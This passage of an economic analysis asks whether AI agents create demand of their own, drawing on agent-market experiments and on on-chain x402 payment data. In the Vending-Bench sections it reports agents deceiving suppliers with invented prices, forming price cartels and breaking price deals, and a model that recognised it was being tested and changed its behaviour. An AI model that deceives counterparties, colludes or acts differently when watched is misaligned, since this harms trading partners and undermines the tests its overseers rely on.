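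Leasing hides some data-centre investment from anyone who relies on company reports. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes deals in which a separate vehicle builds a data centre and a hyperscaler rents it. The hyperscaler reports years of operating expenses instead of a large investment at the start. National accountants would still count the building as investment by its owner, but a list of the biggest technology companies' capital spending would leave it out. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) finds that such off-balance-sheet arrangements are becoming more common.

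Headline totals for AI investment, by contrast, include too much. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) uses a figure of $252.3 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024, but treats it as a broad sign of where money is going rather than a measure of new productive capital. Buying an existing AI company, for example, adds no new servers. The paper also notes that there are not yet comparable worldwide data on the tasks firms delegate to AI.

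Input-output tables could in principle trace each industry's sales through other industries to a final use. But the US tables have no separate industry for AI companies, which are spread across software, data processing and other services. The most detailed tables appear only about every five years, and by then the computing equipment they describe may be out of date. In 2025 the United Nations adopted a revised accounting standard that lists AI separately within software. Once countries apply it, economists will have better figures for how much firms invest in AI, but they will still need other records to find out whose purposes the AI serves.

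## Experiments in which AI agents trade with one another

Since late 2025, several groups have built small markets of AI agents. These experiments show whether agents can agree on prices and complete trades, and whether any agent builds up capital. Experimenters can also record why an agent bought something, which national accounts do not. The purchase may stem from a person's instructions, a rule the experimenters wrote, or the agent's own running costs.

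### Agents that had to earn energy

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether economic behaviour would emerge among agents that needed energy to keep running and had no instructions to trade. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents built on either a GPT or a DeepSeek language model. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for each call to the model, and dropped out when it had none left.

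Agents could gain new energy only by solving computer-security puzzles taken from a Google hacking competition. Three puzzles became available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units of energy, and each could go to only one agent, so energy and access to work were both scarce. The agents could send messages, give each other energy, vote and stand for office. In most worlds their instructions included a sentence telling them to survive, but they had no instructions on whether to trade, lend, share or keep promises.

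In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, agents solved 62 puzzles and made 86 transfers of energy. In 34 of those transfers, the recipient would otherwise have had too little energy for the next daily charge, and 32 of these gifts or loans were large enough to cover it. In worlds where an elected agent assigned the puzzles, some agents also traded votes for work. One elected agent gave a promised puzzle to someone else and later admitted breaking the promise. No general price for energy or work developed, and two worlds had no transfers.

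However, the agents did not earn enough to support themselves. The 62 puzzles brought in 944 units, or about 15 each, so nearly all of them were the easiest kind. Daily charges and model calls came to about 3,800 units, so work covered a quarter of running costs and the agents met the rest from their starting energy. They lasted 11 days on average, compared with about eight if they had earned nothing. Six agents together typically spent 29 units a day, while solving all three puzzles would have earned 70, so more capable models might have kept the economy going.

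Agents could save energy, but however much they held, they could not use it to buy equipment that would make later work easier. Energy became more unequally divided when an elected agent controlled the puzzles.

Zhang and Shang changed one feature at a time to find out what drove the transfers. Each row of the table covers four worlds, and the middle column counts transfers that kept an agent from dropping out.

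| Version | All transfers | Transfers that kept an agent running | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 41 | 12 | 12 |
| No instruction to survive | 46 | 14 | 1 |
| Neutral names for elections and offices | 47 | 16 | 1 |
| Energy has no effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to transfers, but making energy useless almost ended them. The fall in loans is weaker evidence, because loans became just as rare when the researchers merely renamed the offices, and all 12 loans under the standard rules came from two GPT worlds.

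This is the best evidence from any of these experiments that agents will seek resources without being told to. But the experimenters created the need for energy by deciding that each model call would use some and that an agent without any would stop. They were also, in effect, the only customers. No agent had any use for a solved puzzle, and the simulation gave newly created energy for each one. All the agents' income therefore came from outside the group, and transfers between agents only redistributed it.

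Zhang and Shang also ran one world without puzzles, in which the agents exchanged 83 messages but no energy. They conclude that messages, elections and a way to transfer energy were not enough to start trade without productive work. A single world is weak evidence for this, especially because a separate limit on model calls stopped all six agents while they still had energy, so they may never have needed any from each other.

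### Shopping on instructions from people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods on behalf of real people. In December 2025 the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

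The agents could bargain in ordinary language and complete trades, and the employees generally rated the deals as fair. To see whether a better model got better terms, Anthropic ran three more copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Employees with Haiku rated their deals as fair as those with Opus did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices.

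The agents took their buying goals from the interviews, and Anthropic provided the money. Agents could still buy things their users would not have chosen. One employee, for example, received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. That purchase added to sales, but it reflected the agent's mistake about what he wanted rather than any demand of its own.

Another purchase came closer to AI consumption. An employee told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps the balls in its office on Claude's behalf. The agent chose the present, but a person had the idea, set the limit and provided the money.

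No agent built up capital, since the agents kept no money and no goods except the ping-pong balls. After the experiment, Anthropic gave each employee a gift card for the $100, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold.

### Customers made of rules

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) used invented customers instead of real people. Its larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an AI agent acting for each. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. The experimenters specified what every customer wanted, what each business charged and which extras it offered.

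They also decided how much each order was worth. If *V* is the value of a satisfactory order and *P* the price paid, the customer's gain is

*U = V × F − P*

where *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. The order is worth $22, so paying $10 for it produces a gain of $12. If the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses the whole $10.

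Agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible total gain when they were given the three best-matching businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, though still better than a buyer who took the cheapest matching menu without checking the extras. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which rewarded fast replies far more than good quality. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may choose more carefully.

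A smaller model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much without comparing offers. Agents can therefore malfunction and spend more than their customers want. This overspending would stop once somebody noticed the bills, and it led to no growth in this market because the businesses had no way to reinvest their earnings.

Longer business simulations let agents accumulate money. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the location, finds wholesalers by email and sets its own prices. A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, places several agents' machines at the same location and lets the agents trade or cooperate, but scores each one separately. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September for three new models.

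| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All three models made a good profit, though less in competition than alone. Their bargaining was effective but often dishonest. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price.

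Rival agents could also agree on prices, but they did not always keep to them. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a price that might win most of their customers. The incentive to break a promise is the same as in the layoff trap.

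Some models fix prices more often than others. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Hadfield and Koh cite earlier experiments in which independent pricing algorithms also learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

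Formulas determine customer purchases in these games, based on the price, weather, season and day of the week. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo test and recalled from a published paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that failed suppliers and customer complaints were part of the test, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

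Agents in Vending-Bench buy drinks only to resell them, so their demand is derived from the simulated customers' demand. They seek profit because they are instructed to maximise their bank balances. They also need money to keep operating, since an agent that cannot pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated.

One agent turned $500 into more than $10,000, the clearest accumulation in any of these studies, but the result is mostly cash. The agent manages a single machine, and only money in the bank counts at the end of the year, so it makes sense to sell off its stock as the end approaches. It cannot spend the money afterwards. Owners in von Neumann's loop would have put everything into expansion.

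The agent also doesn't pay for its own computing. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs Andon Labs $104 in real fees, and the agent's simulated profit is more than 130 times that. Zhang and Shang's agents, by contrast, earned a quarter of what they used. Both figures are little evidence of whether a real agent could cover its own costs, because the experimenters chose how much to reward the work.

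### Why bargaining skill is not demand

A purchase requires a reason to buy, money, and someone who can agree on terms. These experiments mostly give agents the reason and the money, then measure how well they negotiate the terms. Similarly, someone who buys a hundred houses for clients may not want a house themselves, and if the clients leave, the buying stops, however skilled the buyer is.

Better bargaining can still raise AI income. It might lead to trades that people would otherwise find too much trouble, and 46% of the participants Anthropic asked said they would pay for an agent that bargained for them. But this money would be human spending, so the ceiling would still apply. A closed AI-to-AI market also needs buyers that keep spending when no person wants the result.

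Agents' statements about what they want are poor evidence that they have demand of their own. In Project Deal, one Claude agent said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. An agent that asks for more computing power could likewise be imitating an ambitious executive.

Consistent choices would be better evidence, but findings on whether language models choose consistently conflict. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which the models' choices largely fit textbook economics, and other work that casts doubt on whether their preferences are stable.

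In the worlds where energy had no effect, agents almost stopped giving it to each other but kept competing for puzzles whose only reward was more energy. They made 36 promises of access to work and held 89 contested elections. These worlds all ran for the full 25 days, which left more time for promises, but the rate of contested elections also rose. The agents' interest in work evidently went beyond their need for energy. This interest may reflect training, since developers teach models to complete the tasks they are given.

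### An experiment that could detect AI demand

An experiment to test whether AI agents generate their own demand would have to remove their other reasons for buying and see which purchases continued. It could begin with agents that sell services to people and to each other, such as computing power, software repair and checking of finished work. Each agent would control its own account and could save, buy more computing power, return its money or stop trading without penalty. The instructions would explain these options without telling the agent to earn, expand or survive.

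The experimenters would then remove two sources of demand in turn. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Stage | Purchases between agents per day | What the fall would measure |
|---|---|---|
| People place orders, and agents pay to keep running | 1,000 | |
| People stop ordering | 300 | 700 purchases derived from human demand |
| Agents no longer have to pay to keep running | 50 | 250 purchases to meet running costs |

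The last 50 purchases might reflect demand that the agents generated themselves. If purchases fell to zero as soon as people stopped ordering, the agents would have been only intermediaries. If purchases fell to zero only at the last stage, the agents would have been buying to meet a need the experimenters had imposed.

The experimenters would need to check other explanations for those 50 purchases. Agents might be using up old stock or following habits from the first stage, so the last stage would have to run for a long time, alongside comparison markets in which people kept ordering. Agents might also trade only because a market looks like a task to complete. To test this, the experimenters could give some groups an equally prominent activity without trade. The services and money should be real, because Fable 5.2 behaved differently once it recognised a test.

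All of a model's goals come from its training in some way, which would remain a difficulty for the experiment. But human wants also have causes, such as evolution and upbringing, and economists still count them as demand. The experiment would therefore test whether an agent keeps buying for a purpose that no person currently wants it to pursue, with money that no person directs. A model trained to expand its computing capacity could pass this test, but the result would apply only to models trained in that way.

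The experiment would also have to distinguish spending from growth. Agents that bought 50 things a day until their savings ran out would be consumers, but they could not replace human customers for long. The experimenters should therefore measure whether the agents' capacity grew, using computing hours or completed work rather than turnover.

Electricity would have to come from outside, so the experimenters could give the agents a fixed daily supply, much like the land in Korinek's model. They could then see whether the recipients sold it, saved the proceeds or used it for their own projects. If the agents' market grew after people stopped ordering, it would show that AI agents could become buyers, though they would still depend on human suppliers for power and chips.

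## Payments by AI agents in real markets, and who stands behind them

In late 2026, AI agents were using real money outside experiments to buy gifts, data and computing time. In most cases the money clearly belonged to a person or a firm. In the others, the payment record listed a digital wallet but not its owner.

### Shopping with a person's card

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that carry out tasks for ChatGPT users. In November 2026 the company gave them a way to pay, called ChatGPT Wallet (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). At first it was available only to US Pro subscribers. The wallet replaces the card number with a substitute code, so the agent never receives the number. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user still reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security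 check such as a fingerprint scan.

Meta launched a similar agent, Muse, in September 2026. In November, Ingham's *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) reported that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada. Muse can keep comparing presents after the user closes the app. But according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), it must get the user's approval before every purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card.

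These agents make many of the choices, but the user pays and can refuse a purchase. Statisticians would count the purchases as household consumption, and any fee an AI company earned from them would also be human spending.

The controls may loosen, since OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. If a user set a monthly budget and stopped checking it, an agent could buy things the user did not want. Delegation may grow slowly, because *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that most consumers did not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

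### How a program pays for data

Business agents already have more freedom. Grigera Naón (2026) describes the usual arrangement in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*. A developer puts stablecoins, digital tokens designed to stay worth a dollar each, into an agent's wallet. The agent then buys what it needs for its task without asking anyone. It might pay for recent information, help from a more capable AI model or a security check on some code.

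Most of these purchases are tiny. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) summarises figures from the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis, in which AI model use is the largest category, followed by data and search. A model's answer might cost $0.02 and a piece of generated code $0.08. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* lists a price of $0.05 per credit for agents that query the company's data, and the agents don't need an account.

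Card fees would often exceed such prices, so several companies have developed payment protocols for software. The most widely used is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a code that the designers of the web set aside in the 1990s for paid content and that hardly anyone used. A payment works as follows:

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a table of prices.
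2. The site replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
3. The agent signs a message authorising a transfer of that amount from its wallet, and repeats the request with the message attached.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and submits the transfer to a blockchain, which is a public ledger of payments. The facilitator pays the ledger's processing fee.
5. The site sends the table.

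A person puts money in the wallet beforehand, and usually has to add more later, but nobody approves the payment itself. Chainalysis found that around 90% of the active wallets it considered received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71% a year before. It took this as a sign that developers were paying for continuing work and not just trying the system out.

These payments between machines are intermediate demand, like the routing firm's purchases in the delivery example. If a customer pays a research firm $20 for a market report and the firm's agent makes 140 small purchases to produce it, the ledger records 140 payments, but the customer has spent only $20.

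### Agents as representatives

Economists who study AI agents mostly treat them as representatives of a principal, the person or company that deploys them. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone who has an agent compile price lists for gas grills wants the grill, or a better price for it, and doesn't enjoy watching the agent work.

In another paper called *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe an economy where every consumer has an assistant agent and every business has service agents. When two of these agents trade, they act for a customer and a business, or for two businesses. The paper predicts more very small payments because agents remove the bother of making them. Someone who switches between two music services, for example, might pay each one for what they use instead of subscribing to both. There would be many more payments,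 but the listener might spend less on music.

This account supports the argument for a demand ceiling. The principal provides the money and wants the result, so AI income still depends on what people and their firms will pay for.

The account describes Dots, Muse and a developer's research agent well. But it defines agents as systems that act for a principal, so it cannot show that every future agent will have one. Shahidi and colleagues also explicitly exclude from their analysis superintelligent AI, the kind that writers on gradual disempowerment worry about most.

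### What the payment counts measure

Blockchain payments are public, so anyone can count them. Chainalysis counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents.

Estimates of the money involved differ widely. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites the trading firm Keyrock's figure of more than $73 million. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports a much lower total, based on research that Visa paid for, after the data company Artemis removed the test payments and self-dealing it could identify. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is an academic census of x402 on Base. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the analytics company TRM Labs, covers three blockchains.

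| Source | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million |
| Artemis, for Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | 110 million | $15.0 million |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 137 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | 199 million | $52.7 million |

The totals in the last two rows include payments that were not real trade. x402 does not require the payer to be an AI agent, and an ordinary script leaves the same record. Paying oneself costs almost nothing when the facilitator pays the fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 137 million payments on Base cost about $356,000 in fees. Inflating the count can bring rewards, since public rankings list services by number of payments and some cryptocurrency tokens are marketed on the same figures. When the largest facilitator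 began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, payments fell further than at any other time in the study except when one self-payment campaign ended.

Many of the usual signs of fake trade don't work here, because honest agents also make identical small payments at regular intervals. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's group. They grouped wallets if the same source had funded them or if their addresses matched in ways that were very unlikely to be chance.

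| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21% | 54% |
| To another wallet in a linked group that was not completely closed | 64% | 17% |
| To someone outside any group they could identify | 15% | 29% |

They call only the payments in the top row fictitious. Those in the middle row might include a wallet company moving its customers' money around, much as a payment processor adjusts its internal accounts. If all the middle-row payments were genuine, real trade would come to at most $20.3 million. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from apparently independent payers to services in the main public catalogue. The true figure lies between the two, and blockchain data can't narrow the range.

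Hodge removed self-payments, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then used two tests to identify payers that behaved like agents. The loose test accepted any wallet whose payments were small and varied in size. The strict test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or purchases from more than one seller. Agents accounted for 0.6% of the remaining money (roughly $150,000) under the strict test and 7.5% (roughly $1.9 million) under the loose one.

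Hodge estimates the agents' spending during 2026 at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, roughly what one or two average American households spend. He acknowledges that his tests may miss agents that buy one service repeatedly at a fixed price. But the estimate would have to be thousands of times too low for these payments to matter to a large AI company's revenue.

The timing of the payments is another clue to who is behind them. Ling and colleagues found that wallets paying advertised services were usually busy for part of the day and quiet for the rest, while wallets in the fictitious trade paid at nearly the same rate around the clock. One would expect the daily rhythm if people were setting the tasks.

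Public ledgers cover only a small part of what agents buy. A company's agent can also charge purchases to the company's cloud account or credit card. Only the companies involved can see those payments, which could total far more than the payments on public ledgers. The seller does at least know who holds the account, and the holder is normally a firm or a person.

### Permeable and sealed economies

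If AI agents mostly spend other people's money in ordinary markets, they do not yet form a separate economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. It classifies these economies by origin and by permeability, which describes how separate they are from ordinary markets.

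An agent economy is intentional if people design it for a purpose, and emergent if it arises as firms and consumers adopt agents. It is permeable if it and the human economy affect each other, and impermeable if they don't. A fully permeable, emergent economy would be agents taking part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people choose otherwise.

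They would prefer more separation, mainly for safety. Automated traders probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed within minutes, and a similar failure among agents could spread to ordinary businesses. A special currency for agents might slow the damage if people controlled its exchange for ordinary money. But permeability depends on everyone's combined choices, so no single company can set it.

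Tomašev and colleagues also write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and traditional businesses. This supports the ceiling argument only if "useless" means useless to people. Bukharin made much the same complaint about Tugan's coal and iron, but his complaint did not show that production would stop.

A permeable economy could also escape the ceiling. Suppose AI firms owned their mines and power stations, sold only to each other, and competed with farmers for land. Their land purchases would raise food prices, so the two economies would affect each other even though no person bought anything from the AI firms. An AI-to-AI market can therefore be closed, because no person uses its output, and still be permeable, because it affects the human economy or is affected by it.

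The markets of 2026 are highly permeable and mostly emergent. Dots and Muse buy from ordinary businesses using people's cards or payment accounts, though some shops block them. Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Amazon blocks Muse, while Shopify lets it pay in the stores that use its platform. Engineers designed x402, but nobody planned the market that formed around it. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money on x402 was in USDC, a stablecoin tied to the dollar.

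Fictitious trade is the closest thing to a sealed economy in these records. Ling and colleagues found four groups of wallets that moved $779,489 among themselves and paid nothing to anyone outside. In a separate campaign, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. These loops need no customers, but unlike von Neumann's loop, which ends each round with more robots and steel, they produce nothing and end each round with the same dollars.

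### The search for an agent that pays its own way

An AI agent could begin to replace a human customer if it earned money from others, paid its own running costs and used the surplus to expand. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which agents would sell services for cryptocurrency and use the proceeds to bid for computing power and electricity. This would create "closed loops" in which agents could maintain themselves without people handling their finances. The system is only a design, and Xu writes that today's agents ultimately depend on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys.

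Agents already sell services to one another. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running count of such activity, lists about 414,000 jobs between agents on Base and about $1.0 million in payments between agents over its whole record. But only 584 of the 39,843 addresses that had ever paid belonged to agents identified on the site, and 87% of the agent payments it tracked came from 446 addresses. Its counts don't show whether the sellers covered their costs or who gave the buyers their money.

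Most sellers on x402 earn too little to support an agent. Ling and colleagues found 624 recipients in the main catalogue that had ever received a payment on Base. Half had taken in less than $4 in total, and only 97 had taken in at least $100. By comparison, Andon Labs spent $104 on model fees to have GPT-6 Sol run a vending machine for one simulated year. Many of these sellers are probably ordinary data services with other income, so the figures are better evidence of the market's size than of whether the sellers can survive.

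Wallet records can also make an agent look self-supporting when it isn't. Ling and colleagues traced 337 wallets linked to an operator called lnpay, which made about 31.6 million payments to a central wallet. The 337 wallets funded these payments from $1.26 million of x402 receipts, so they appeared to be spending their own earnings. But only $314 of that came from outside the group, and the central wallet returned 98% of what it collected to the original funder.

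Ling and colleagues, Hodge, ASPERN and Xu do not identify any agent that earns its income from independent customers, pays all its costs and reinvests the rest without a person paying in the end. Such an agent could exist undetected, because a blockchain address does not reveal its owner and an agent's computing bill may go through an ordinary company account. If AI could legally own property, such agents would be easier to set up and perhaps easier to find.

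Even a self-supporting agent could depend entirely on human demand. Suppose one earns $100 a month by checking code for other agents, spends $60 on computing and uses the remaining $40 to run a second copy of itself. It no longer needs money from its own developer, but its customers pay it with money from theirs. It is in the same position as the computing company that used its profit from parcel deliveries to buy servers. The agent would count against the ceiling only if its customers, and their customers in turn, also covered their spending from their own earnings.

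The payments on Base don't look like a network of that kind. Payments between two parties hardly ever go in both directions, and the largest recipients share almost no payers. An ordinary shop's payments would follow the same pattern, because customers pay the shop and it pays its suppliers by other means.
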